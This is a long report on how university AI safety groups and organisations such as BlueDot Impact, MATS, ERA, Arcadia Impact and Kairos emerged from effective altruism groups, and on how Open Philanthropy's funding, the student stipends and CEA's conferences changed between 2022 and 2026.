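This training suits a few intensive weeks better than a part-time club. In spring 2025, Georgia Tech's group began grouping students to work through ARENA alongside their classes, with help on request. About 40 took part, but only two still work with the group. Its organisers have closed the programme and now hold two- or three-hour workshops on a single subject. In the 2024 votes, organisers had preferred long sessions to weekly ones by three to one, and Georgia Tech's experience is some of the clearest evidence for any of those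 votes.

Research is even harder to organise. The Harvard and MIT groups matched 20 students with mentors in autumn 2022. One organiser guessed that six to ten projects were under way and that almost none of the students had done research before. He thought the main benefit was what they learned, and had told applicants that some of his projects would probably not help with AI safety at all. He advised a group without experienced mentors to teach machine learning instead, because a badly supervised project could put students off the subject.

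Georgia Tech's organisers later supervised six projects themselves and expected only two to produce something publishable. They also encouraged students to develop ideas from the project list of SPAR, a programme that pairs students with researchers, and offered to help them find mentors, but nobody followed through.

For these reasons, organisers in 2024 broadly agreed that groups should send members to outside programmes such as SPAR and MATS, which have their own mentors, and concentrate on what has to happen on campus. But these programmes have become competitive. A University of Chicago organiser argued that a group is most useful to talented first-year students with no research experience, who have little chance of getting into SPAR. Georgia Tech's organisers replied that almost all the new undergraduates who asked to do research with them already had some exposure to research.

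### What groups took from the EA fellowship

AI safety groups kept the weekly format of the EA introductory fellowship, including a final session on careers. The free food, retreats and personal attention to promising students also come from EA groups. Organisers in both movements can use a complete syllabus written by someone else. *A collection of resources for intro fellowship organisers* links to two EA syllabuses, from Oxford and Harvard, each with guides for facilitators.

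AI safety groups teach very different material from EA groups. The EA course at Williams College spends one week in eight on AI, and only after students have learned about expected value, the practice of weighing each possible result by how likely it is.

All eight weeks of MIT AI Alignment's course *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) are about AI. Students can start by learning how neural networks work at their own pace. They then study forecasts of AI progress, how training can give AI systems the wrong goals, and how this could lead to disaster. Two weeks cover technical remedies, including testing AI systems for deception and monitoring those that might be working against their users. A week on governance includes liability law and American limits on chip exports to China.

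The MIT course leaves out cause comparison and moral philosophy, so a student can finish it without forming a view on longtermism or deciding whether AI matters more than malaria. It also has no equivalent of the Williams week on criticisms, though participants can presumably raise objections in any session.

Machine learning is the main addition, but groups teach most of it after the introductory course. Organisers voted against practical work at the start because students rarely finish coding exercises at home. The University of Southern California's group may be an exception. One of its founders taught a mixture of Ngo's readings and a more technical course, and had the impression that students liked the coding assignments best.

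The two kinds of course also use different facilitators. In EA groups, people who had just finished the introductory course often taught the next one. In the AI safety courses at Harvard and MIT in 2022, all but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic of their group, and most were doctoral students. This raised the standard of discussion and made the courses look more serious to technical students, but few universities have enough AI safety researchers to do the same.

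### The leading groups in 2025–2026

Both Boston-area groups are now much larger than an ordinary student club. MIT AI Alignment has more than 300 active members and 1,300 people on its messaging workspace, and people from outside MIT can join. In autumn 2026, its course sections have about ten students and two facilitators each. They meet over dinner in the group's office and have no homework. Harvard's group is more selective and has had around 95 members from the college and graduate schools, including law, business and government. It runs separate technical and policy courses. More than 100 people have applied for the policy course in the past, and about half got in, according to *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*.

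The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) now also runs research fellowships. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* describes a nine-week programme that provides a mentor, a $10,000 stipend and free housing for people from elsewhere. Participants in the spring version could spend up to $10,000 on computing and shared an office with the two student groups, according to CBAI's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Promising students in Boston can therefore go from a first reading group to paid research within the same set of organisations.

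Groups have also focused more on graduate students and professors. In 2025 Georgia Tech's organisers argued that a first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become useful in industry, while most graduate students only need to change their research topic. If powerful AI might arrive soon, graduate students look like a better use of a group's effort. The Chicago organiser disagreed, arguing that student groups should plan for AGI being more than five years away, because that is when they can do the most good.

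Organisers in 2024 found graduate students hard to attract, but in 2025–26 Georgia Tech's courses accepted about 70 master's and doctoral students and roughly as many undergraduates. The organisers also met about eight new professors, and at least six have promised to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. Georgia Tech quotes a doctoral student, Glenn Matlin, who calls the group "a third lab" because he recruits so many undergraduates there for his own projects.

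These groups' output is harder to measure. Harvard's members released more than 24 papers and policy works in the summer of 2024, according to AI Safety Student Team's *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024). But the authors include doctoral students, a postdoctoral researcher and someone who had already joined Anthropic, and three of the papers are about medical scans. Many of these authors would have published without a student group.

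In 2025–26, more than 15 members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles, at employers and programmes including METR, Anthropic and MATS. The organisers described the year as an outlier. They had noticed that almost everyone who won a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. They now spend most of their time on a few people who show that interest, and no longer try to persuade everyone who takes the course.

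## Which AI safety organisations grew out of EA groups?

Campus AI safety groups depend on outside organisations for their syllabus, grants and the research placements their members apply for. Several of the main organisations began inside an EA group or an EA-funded university project on existential risk, though none has "effective altruism" in its name.

| Parent | New organisation | Date of change | What it kept | What it dropped |
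|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge EA group | BlueDot Impact | 2022 | The AI safety course and the team behind it | The EA name; later, a course on alternative proteins |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | MATS | By December 2023 | Research training with a mentor | Stanford's name |
| Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative | ERA | December 2022 | A paid summer research fellowship | Student activities; later, climate and nuclear risk |
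| London EA Hub | Arcadia Impact | Around January 2024 | EA groups, AI safety work and an office | The EA name |
| CEA's groups team | Kairos | 2024 | Mentoring for AI safety organisers | Support for EA groups |

### From the Cambridge course to BlueDot Impact

In 2022 the people who ran the Cambridge EA group's AI safety course set up BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, to work only on courses. They brought a second course on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for meat and other animal products. At that point BlueDot still taught two subjects an EA group would have taught, and it planned courses on other global problems.

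The name caused some annoyance, because another organisation called BlueDot already worked in biosecurity. The founders had been considering names since summer 2021, and nearly everyone they surveyed preferred this one. They also expected little confusion, since students mostly knew the programmes by the courses' own names, such as AGI Safety Fundamentals.

BlueDot Impact's *About us* dates the first AI safety course to 2022, with 400 participants, although the Cambridge group had been teaching it since 2021. It lists 900 people trained by 2023, 3,500 by 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026. The page doesn't label these as running totals, but they appear to be, since another organiser gives a figure of about 2,500 participants for 2024 alone. BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026.

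Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot Impact £300,000 for general support in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*. The organisation, which began as a student course, has now raised $71 million, employs 20 people and plans to employ 50 within a year. It has also awarded $12.6 million to people who want to change careers or start projects.

BlueDot no longer offers its course on alternative proteins and now teaches AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its account of its history starts with "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" and does not mention the EA group that ran them.

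### Stanford's research programme and Cambridge's fellowship

The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, the parent of MATS, was only partly an EA project. It began after Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and Paul Edwards, who directed a programme on science, technology and society, started a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and were surprised by how many students wanted to take it. Luby told a reporter that someone from effective altruism then contacted him, as did Open Philanthropy. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) describes the two professors as the initiative's leaders and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of Stanford's EA group, as a student collaborator.

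Open Philanthropy paid for between 10 and 20 summer projects, at $7,500 a student. Climate change was the most popular subject among applicants. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy added $1.5 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

The initiative, known as SERI, tried out the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS) in late 2021 for people who had finished a reading course and had no obvious way to begin research. It drew the first intake from the Cambridge AI safety course, which an EA group had created. SERI asked the course's facilitators to recommend participants, interviewed them, and paid those it chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks. Each scholar rewrote and extended an existing piece of research. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and at first the only mentor, then decided who would go on to two months of original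 work.

Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for that first programme. By October 2022 SERI was advertising 17 mentors, including Richard Ngo, who had written the Cambridge syllabus. The fourth round, in summer 2023, had 60 scholars and $1,240,840 from Open Philanthropy. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that only 30 per cent of the scholars were students, and calls the programme "formerly SERI MATS".

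MATS now describes itself as independent. Its chief executive is Ryan Kidd, the former Queensland EA organiser mentioned in Asya Bergal's essay. SERI still covers several dangers, and its 2026 symposium included sessions on weapons of mass destruction as well as AI.

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) began in April 2021 as a university project. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, set up its best-known activity, a paid summer fellowship for young researchers. In December 2022 the fellowship became a separate nonprofit, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI went back to being a student group. Open Philanthropy had given ERA about $1.75 million by the end of 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*.

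In 2023 ERA's fellowship still covered climate change and nuclear war along with AI and biosecurity, and some fellows had never worked on existential risk before. The organisers told participants that some of them were strongly attached to EA, that others were not, and that nobody had to take a view. According to ERA's review of that summer, they also invited speakers critical of the movement. The main fellowship for 2026 covers only AI, and a smaller one alongside it covers AI and biosecurity.

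### Why the projects changed their names

In each of these cases, people who knew one another through EA or its funders started a project with Open Philanthropy's money. When it grew, they made it a separate organisation with a name that did not refer to EA. Its teachers then looked for participants more widely.

They gave mostly practical reasons for the new names. ERA explained that people confused CERI with SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI, and that a new name might help it reach different applicants. One reader thought the change was a mistake because "Cambridge" carried more prestige than the new name ever would. The team replied that it might want to run the fellowship somewhere else.

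Organisers were already leaving EA out of their organisations' names before FTX collapsed. The two existential risk initiatives did so in 2020 and 2021, when the movement's reputation was good, and BlueDot's founders were looking for a name more than a year before the collapse. FTX's failure may have encouraged organisers to do this more often. ERA made its announcement a month after the failure, so its explanation about acronyms could have hidden a wish to get away from EA's damaged reputation.

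The evidence that participants increasingly came from outside EA is weaker. BlueDot could hardly have trained 10,000 people by recruiting only from EA groups. But MATS has focused more on helping people who already want to do AI safety research progress faster than on attracting newcomers, and such people are more likely than most to know EA. Kidd defended this focus by arguing that training a researcher takes years and mentors are scarce. He added that the programme accepted about 15 per cent of applicants and turned away many who were already very capable.

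### Arcadia Impact and the chapters that did not divide

Arcadia Impact was originally called the London EA Hub, and it stayed involved in EA after changing its name. Its co-director, Joe Hardie, started an EA group at the University of Sussex when he knew little about the movement. Through the group he met people who wanted to organise full-time after graduating, which Open Philanthropy was then offering to pay for. They founded the Hub to help student groups at four London universities, and Open Philanthropy gave it $445,000 in November 2022.

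By the time the hub became Arcadia Impact, around January 2024, it was also running Safe AI London, which taught students about AI risk, and an office for people working on different causes. In about eight months, 191 people, including guests, had used the office. The announcement of the new name advertised two jobs, one leading support for EA groups and the other leading AI safety work. Open Philanthropy continued to fund both kinds of group. Its *Arcadia Impact* records a grant of $405,254 in November 2023 and another of about $1.6 million.

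Arcadia has since moved towards AI and towards people with more experience. Hardie told an interviewer that a recent round of LASR Labs, Arcadia's technical research programme, received about 500 applications. A second programme finds experienced engineers to work on AI safety projects, including testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A third prepares people for jobs in AI governance.

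Yet Arcadia also gives students research projects in animal welfare and global health, and it helps London's EA groups run the introductory Arete Fellowship. Safe AI London, the part of Arcadia most like a campus AI safety group, had meanwhile shrunk to little more than a website and a newsletter because the staff were busy with other programmes. When Arcadia registered as a charity in February 2025, its stated purposes still included education about health, poverty and animals, according to Open Charities' *Arcadia Impact*.

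Arcadia does not fit the recruitment pattern either. Hardie said most people who joined LASR Labs already understood AI safety fairly well, partly because of where Arcadia advertised. Almost all of the first engineers were people the team knew.

The most likely explanation is that Arcadia never split. The founders of BlueDot and ERA each took one programme out of a parent organisation that did other things, so they could concentrate on it. Arcadia's staff instead renamed the whole hub, and four EA groups still needed their help. A name change alone is weak evidence that an organisation has stopped working on EA's other causes.

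In France, EffiSciences began as a student group at the *écoles normales supérieures*, a set of elite universities. Its organisers later created ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. Both are now independent. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative was the idea of a former director of EA Switzerland and later became the research fellowship Pivotal.

Pivotal has since run in London at LISA, an AI safety office that Kidd co-founded and that opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues listed BlueDot and a MATS programme among its early occupants, so the office has housed several projects that had separated from different parent organisations.

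Other chapters supported AI safety projects as they would any others, without spinning off a separate organisation. EA Netherlands runs a shared office in Amsterdam, where the founders of Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, worked together after two of them met at EA Global. EA Sweden handles employment and grants for people working on EA subjects, and supported six people in one year.

City and national EA groups also had less reason than university groups to divide into separate EA and AI safety groups. CEA had paid city and national EA organisers for years, but nobody ran an equivalent programme for AI safety. One organiser complained in March 2025 that there were almost no professionally run local AI safety groups, and that funders and colleagues told anyone who wanted to start one to send people to BlueDot instead. BlueDot was then accepting 28 per cent of applicants to its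 alignment course and 47 per cent to its governance course. The organiser thought local groups could teach some of the applicants BlueDot didn't accept, and BlueDot's Dewi Erwan largely agreed. The organiser conceded that most people should still take BlueDot's course unless a good local group could teach them.

### Kairos

CEA deliberately created Kairos to support AI safety groups. In 2023 CEA had spent two semesters matching organisers of these groups with mentors, through a programme designed for EA groups. It then hired Agustín Covarrubias to build separate support for them and make that support independent of CEA within about six months.

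Covarrubias wanted these groups to have everything EA groups had, including guides, mentors and retreats. He thought they also needed some things EA groups did not, such as technical training and different ways of talking to the public. Covarrubias (2023) wrote in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* that the existing programme's public identity was "heavily focused on EA groups", and that a separate identity would help to reach organisers outside the movement. He was less sure that he would need those organisers, because outside outreach might matter less if the standard for new organisers was high enough.

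Kairos began in mid-2024. Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced it publicly that October in *Introducing Kairos*, saying it would run the mentoring programme from CEA and take over SPAR, whose research projects last three months. Open Philanthropy gave it $886,285 the same month, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. Co-founder Topaz had been through most of the institutions in the EA route. Topaz's forum profile lists EA Global, a local EA group, advice from 80,000 Hours and the Cambridge AI safety course.

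Open Philanthropy handed its funding for student AI safety groups over to Kairos in 2025, and Kairos combined the money with mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each organiser has regular calls with someone more experienced and can attend workshops. Another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, holds the money for groups that have no legal entity. Their organisers spend it with a fixed-limit card, so they avoid the tax problems of receiving a grant personally. Experienced organisers can apply for funding without a mentor. EA groups cannot join, and Kairos tells them to apply to CEA.

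In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos had grown from three employees that January to 12 when it announced the grant, and hoped to have 18 by the end of the year. It has taken over a series of short workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity and started a residency for non-researchers, and it plans to help others found organisations. One sympathetic reader worried that it was starting too many things at once.

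Kairos has also decided to spend more on university groups. Its founders had feared that if powerful AI came soon, young people would not be ready in time to help. They first estimated that the best participants needed one to three years to do useful work, but now estimate five to nine months. The new estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth in SPAR and the top 30 per cent in Pathfinder. It also reflects greater risk-taking, with more of these people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs.

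SPAR accepted a little over 150 people per round when Kairos was looking for its third employee, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 in the 2026 round. Applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants said they had become interested because of recent events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Much of the increase came from weaker candidates, though the number of strong ones also rose. Some of these applicants may know EA, but news about AI is now bringing in people whom organisers once had to find through campus EA groups.

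### How many groups there are

Published figures on growth count different things.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | At least 16 | University groups with substantial AI safety activities, mostly EA groups |
| November 2022 | About 30 | University groups with substantial AI safety activities |
| 2024 | About 70 | University AI safety groups |
| Before Pathfinder opened in 2025 | About 50 | Groups in the network Kairos supported |
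| Autumn 2025 | 65, at 51 universities | Pathfinder fellows, who are individual organisers |
| 2026 | More than 100 a semester | Organisers in Pathfinder |
| July 2026 | 37 of the top 100 | US universities with an AI safety group |

Pathfinder grew fastest in these figures, from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos. The number of groups did not necessarily grow sevenfold, because about 70 already existed in 2024, when the mentoring programme was small, and many organisers who now join Pathfinder would previously have applied to Open Philanthropy for money.

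One campus can also have several organisers. In autumn 2025 there were about 1.3 fellows per university. If that ratio still holds, 100 organisers would represent nearly 80 universities. The number of groups is probably higher, because some run without Pathfinder, but the figures do not show whether that number has grown much since 2024.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which former student organisers launched in July 2026 with money from Kairos, compiled the American figure. It estimated that even among the top 30 universities, about 200,000 students attended one without a group. Its founders argue that groups have depended on the rare student who decides to start one with little help. Other capable students may never have considered it, may not know that funding exists, or may not want to become the AI safety person on campus.

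Their list of 36 priority universities and colleges supports part of this argument. It includes Penn, Vanderbilt and Williams, which all had introductory EA courses, so an EA group evidently did not always lead to an AI safety group. The University of Southern California is also on the list, although students there had already founded an AI safety group. That group has probably closed or become inactive, which a count of new groups would not show.

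The initiative's organisers ask people to refer any student who might make a good founder, even if the chance is small. They then offer advice and, if necessary, do some of the early work themselves or send volunteers from other groups. They began with the United States because they knew its universities best, but they already accept suggestions from elsewhere and expect to expand.

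## How did Open Philanthropy change what it paid for?

Most of the organisations that grew out of EA groups received grants from the same small team at Open Philanthropy. In March 2022 it was called the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team and had four members. Four years later it had 11, a third of the staff choosing AI grants at Open Philanthropy, which had been renamed Coefficient Giving. Asya Bergal, one of the original four, wrote in March 2026 that the team now worked mostly on AI.

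In those four years the team took new names, split its main call for proposals in two and handed its student groups to other organisations. Decisions about who could apply for money, and where, made more difference than the new names, which had little effect by themselves.

### Looking for new projects

In her March 2022 update, Claire Zabel said the team would spend less time evaluating grants and more time creating programmes people could apply to, such as scholarships and grants to develop university courses. The team already knew its main grantees well, and it learned much less from a fifth evaluation of the same organisation than from the first. Its surveys suggested that past grants had brought promising people into longtermist work at a reasonable rate. The money available for such work had also grown so much that most similar projects would qualify for funding. Zabel thought the time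 of people who shared the team's aims was now scarcer than money.

This made Zabel willing to spend more money to save time. Persuading someone to change career through an adviser at 80,000 Hours costs a moderate amount of money and takes a lot of the adviser's time. A scholarship costs far more but needs no adviser. Zabel thought scholarships achieved less per dollar but more per hour of scarce labour, so the team offered them too. By March the team had committed over $65 million for 2022, more than in the whole of 2021. She regretted asking grantees for so much information for so long, though she also worried that the team would start to favour projects with impressive numbers.

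AI safety was one of five areas Zabel was considering for expansion. The others were books and videos about EA and new technology, training in clear reasoning, EA outreach beyond its existing centres, and advertising. She admitted to flinching from the most pessimistic arguments about AI, which largely made sense to her but frightened her. She still expected the team's grants to substantially enlarge the EA and longtermist community. In early 2022 the team had changed how it looked for projects but still planned to build a broad movement.

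### One funder for student groups

A few months later the team took over most of the funding for student organisers. Bergal and Zabel announced the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid part-time and full-time organisers and covered their groups' expenses. CEA closed its programme for focus universities, including the Campus Specialist posts it had advertised the previous December, and referred organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy.

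The EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, stopped funding university groups in August 2022. It told them to apply to Open Philanthropy or, if they needed only expenses, to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund was short of staff, and its managers believed that student organisers had an outsized effect on EA's culture, so the main funder of student groups should have time to think carefully about them. They expected Open Philanthropy to be somewhat stricter. Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68 per cent of applications, while the fund had accepted just under 85 per cent of applications from university groups.

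The managers acknowledged that this left more decisions to one funder. A single funder is more likely to repeat the same mistake across many grants. Some students might also hesitate to apply to Open Philanthropy because it would decide on many of their later requests.

The fellowship accepted groups concerned with EA, longtermism, rationality, forecasting, biosecurity or risks from advanced AI, at any university. A student could therefore apply for pay to run an AI safety club with no connection to the campus EA group. EA groups were also eligible, even if their members cared mainly about global poverty. Open Philanthropy had opened the fellowship to AI safety groups and EA groups on equal terms a year before it took "effective altruism" out of the team's name.

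### A new name and two calls for proposals

In what appears to be a spring 2023 newsletter, Open Philanthropy still listed these grants under "Effective Altruism Community Growth". By October the team was called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session for job applicants, gives the reason for dropping "longtermism" from the name: people can work on the dangers of AI and pandemics without holding that philosophical view. Staff said the new name did not reflect any "sharp break" in practice. Open Philanthropy had already called this part of its work "global catastrophic risks" in 2015.

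The question was about longtermism, so the answer did not explain why "effective altruism" was also dropped from the name. FTX's collapse, less than a year before the renaming, may have been one reason.

The clearest practical change that autumn was in hiring. Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 posts across its teams working on catastrophic risks. For its capacity-building team, it sought some grantmakers specifically for AI safety and others for university groups. In spring 2024, the team's web page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, described "a special focus on biosecurity and risks from advanced AI".

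In August 2024 the team replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new calls. Rose and Bergal's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covered AI. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk* covered EA, biosecurity, forecasting and several other subjects. The division was partly administrative, since the same team handled both calls and told applicants that their choice was unlikely to affect the result.

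But the AI call covered more kinds of work. It invited proposals for reading groups, books, films, podcasts, career advice and shared offices, as well as training and events. The other call covered only programmes and events, so someone who wanted to write a new introduction to EA had to use the team's general application form.

The AI call also included ideas for events aimed at people a campus EA group would rarely have reached, such as a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and a weekly London meeting for mid-career people. It did not require any link to EA. Rose and Bergal wrote that the team had funded few AI events before. By March 2026, Bergal listed events run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, among the team's biggest grantees, so this part of the call seems to have led to new spending.

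### Student groups change hands

On 10 December 2024 Eli Rose announced that the team would stop accepting applications from EA student groups at the end of the month. Those groups would have to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run a similar programme before 2022. AI safety groups would still apply to Open Philanthropy. It would stop offering stipends to undergraduate organisers of either kind of group.

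Rose gave several reasons for the change. Student groups need a lot of attention for the size of their grants, and the team was working in more areas than in 2022. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, also wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. CEA knew the EA groups better because it already mentored their organisers and held retreats for them. Although the change looked like a decision to keep AI and drop EA, Rose said that the team valued student groups as highly as before and that Good Ventures was not withdrawing from EA groups.

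Later events support this explanation. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the rest of the programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, again because a specialist organisation could give organisers more active support. Open Philanthropy said no clear candidate had been available to take over these groups earlier. Kairos was only a few months old when the EA groups moved to CEA.

The July transfer changed little about the funding itself. Kairos promised to fund AI safety groups at similar levels and by a similar standard, with slightly different criteria. Open Philanthropy now supported most student groups indirectly, through its grants to Kairos and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

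EA groups lost more in the first transfer than AI safety groups did in the second. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) told organisers that it would pay for food, banners and retreats, but it set amounts for particular expenses, whereas Open Philanthropy had let groups decide. The Centre had already taken over paying the only two full-time EA organisers and had no immediate plans to pay part-time ones.

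In January 2025 Rose corrected the announcement to say that graduate students could still receive stipends for running groups on subjects other than EA. According to Open Philanthropy's page for the programme, this remained the rule in 2025. AI safety groups therefore kept one advantage, because a doctoral student could receive a stipend for running one, while CEA offered nothing equivalent for an EA group.

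### The argument over stipends

At the end of 2024, undergraduates running groups part-time typically received $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain. Open Philanthropy's surveys found that pay made organisers more motivated and led them to work more hours, and that some could not have organised without it. They also found that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments, and that some organisers avoided mentioning that they were paid.

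Rose called the decision difficult. Rose thought students already explaining unusual ideas about AI or charity should not also have to defend being paid to do it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, objected that if stipends were a good use of money, ending them to look frugal was wasteful. He said organisers would now have to explain why a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness had ignored cost-effectiveness because other students found the payments odd. Another commenter replied that a student group's main task is to attract people, so its reputation is part of what the money buys. Almost every other student society relies on volunteers. The reply is reasonable, but Rose didn't estimate how many recruits the stipends had put off, so nobody could weigh those lost recruits against the extra hours of work.

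Critics also worried about students who needed the money. One organiser, who ran an EA group alone, wrote that a grant had mattered most in getting the group started, because without it they would have needed a paid job that left no time for the group. Others doubted that many organisers were in this position. One commenter suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need, at ordinary campus wages. That would have addressed the problem fairly cheaply, and would probably have looked less odd to other students than the existing rates.

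### Coefficient Giving

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It wanted to work with more donors, and its old name had led some journalists to think it was part of OpenAI. Its subject areas became funds. The capacity-building team's work came under two of them, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, but the team kept its members, structure and projects.

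Coefficient Giving said that its relationship with EA had not changed and that it would continue to fund CEA. According to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the second fund supports projects that strengthen the EA movement, among other work. In March 2026, Bergal still named CEA as one of the team's biggest grantees.

The division is mostly an accounting matter for now, but it could have practical effects later because outside donors can support one fund without the other. A donor worried about AI could fund AI safety courses but not EA conferences. Coefficient Giving accepts that donors' choices may produce a different balance between funds than it would have chosen.

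EA Funds, which runs the EA Infrastructure Fund, is making a sharper change by closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. For now, the new fund will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where that work involves AI.

### How much money

The published totals come from two sources that measure different things.

| Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
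| 2021 | $109 million | Grants from all funders except FTX for "meta" work |
| 2022 | $193 million | The same |
| 2023 | $117 million | The same |
| Spring 2024 to about spring 2025 | About $90 million | Grants from Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team |
| 2025 | Over $150 million | The same team |

The first three figures come from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), an EA organisation that studied the funding for a group of donors. "Meta" work helps others do good, so the totals include research comparing causes and charities, and efforts to persuade people to donate. Those two categories received about a quarter of the money. CEARCH left out FTX because of the demands for repayment. The $90 million is the difference between two totals that Open Philanthropy showed on the team's web page about a year apart. Bergal gave the 2025 figure.

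The figures of $117 million for 2023 and $150 million for 2025 therefore do not show that EA community building grew. A better comparison uses the team's own grants, which CEARCH found tripled from 2021 to 2022 and then fell to twice the 2021 level. The team committed about $60 million in 2021, which would put the 2022 peak at about $180 million. CEARCH's total for all of Open Philanthropy's meta grants, $299 million over the three years, implies a peak of no more than about $150 million. On either estimate, the team's spending in 2025 was probably close to its 2022 level, after a dip that followed FTX's collapse.

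CEARCH's figures also show that most of this money already had a longtermist purpose. Excluding fundraising and research on causes, the total for 2021–2023 was $314 million. Of that, $259 million, or more than four-fifths, went to longtermist projects, including those on AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The team's shift towards AI was therefore much smaller than its changes of name suggest.

### Did the funder drive the change?

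Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of the money CEARCH counted, and EA Funds, another of the largest funders, depended heavily on it. Some of CEARCH's interviewees and survey respondents complained that this dominance distorted the community and made it less accountable.

People running EA organisations also reported following Open Philanthropy's lead. In an anonymous survey before a 2023 meeting of senior people in the movement, respondents rated how much their organisations ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for CEA. Only 23 of the 45 people invited replied. Several of those invited, including Zabel, worked at Open Philanthropy, and their answers could have raised the average. The gap is still large, and is consistent with a single funder paying for most of the work. But general deference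 does not show who first had the idea of separate AI safety groups.

The dates suggest that students turned to AI safety groups before Open Philanthropy did. AI safety clubs already existed at Stanford and elsewhere when Open Philanthropy announced its fellowship in summer 2022. According to one of the career histories Bergal collected, seven to ten people at Harvard met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk before the university had a formal AI safety team, and one of them later became the team's director. Bergal also credits full-time Stanford students with starting MATS. Open Philanthropy's grants for the Boston bootcamps and its separate call for AI projects came later.

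These students had some help from Open Philanthropy, however. It had funded the Stanford initiative and the first MATS programme, and its grantee CEA had supported Stanford's EA organisers. Open Philanthropy had helped to produce some of the AI groups' founders, even if it did not ask them to leave EA out of the name.

Open Philanthropy's influence on what came next is clearer. Students could start a reading group with a syllabus and some free food, but they could not have paid for offices near Harvard and MIT or a national mentoring programme. The number of AI safety groups also more than doubled between November 2022 and 2024, while the fellowship was available to them. It is unclear how much of that growth the money caused, because ChatGPT was drawing students to the subject in the same two years.

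## What changed at EA Global and the Centre for Effective Altruism?

CEA got most of its money from the same Open Philanthropy team, and its board was open to a change of direction when it looked for a new chief executive. In February 2024, CEA held a conference that did not cover global poverty or animal welfare. Six months later, it announced that it would keep serving all of EA's causes, although its programmes already focused more on AI safety than on any other cause.

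### Attendance

In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) held EA Global conferences in London, San Francisco and Washington, each with about 1,300 to 1,500 people. According to CEA's *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*, it had last held three in one year in 2017, when they drew about 1,200 people in total. For 2023 CEA cut most travel grants and some meals, and expected around 1,000 people at each event.

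| Year | EA Global attendance | EAGx conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1,300–1,500 at each of three events | 9 |
| 2023 | About 1,500 in London, the second of three events | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,870 across three events (2,294 different people) | 11 |
| 2025 | 2,943 different people, with 1,596 in London | 10 |
| 2026 | More than 1,000 expected in San Francisco | 10 planned |

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team* gives the figure of 2,870, which apparently includes people once for each conference they attended. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) counts each person only once and reports that attendance rose 28 per cent in 2025. If people went to as many conferences each as they had in 2024, the 2025 total would be roughly 3,700 attendances, a little below the 3,900 to 4,500 of 2022. EA Global shrank after FTX's collapse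 and has probably recovered most of the loss.

London 2025 was the largest EA Global up to then, according to *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025). Solar reported in *David Solar's quick takes* that the 2026 London conference had already received more applications by early May.

The regional EAGx conferences drew 3,238 different people in 2025, up from 2,866. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has also added EA Summits, one-day events for newcomers. It supported three in 2024 and nine in 2025, and planned at least 23 for 2026, according to CEA's *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team* (2026).

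CEA held its East Coast conference in Washington for one year, then moved it to Boston in 2023 and to New York in 2025. When CEA considered returning to Washington, some people who worked in the city objected that an EA Global would draw unwanted attention to their work, partly because EA had a bad reputation in some policy circles.

### The catastrophic-risks conference of 2024

EA Global: Bay Area in February 2024 covered only AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other global catastrophic risks, and related work such as policy and community building. CEA's main funders and most of its events staff cared most about these risks. The Bay Area conference already attracted mainly people focused on AI safety, and attendees from other causes had found few colleagues there.

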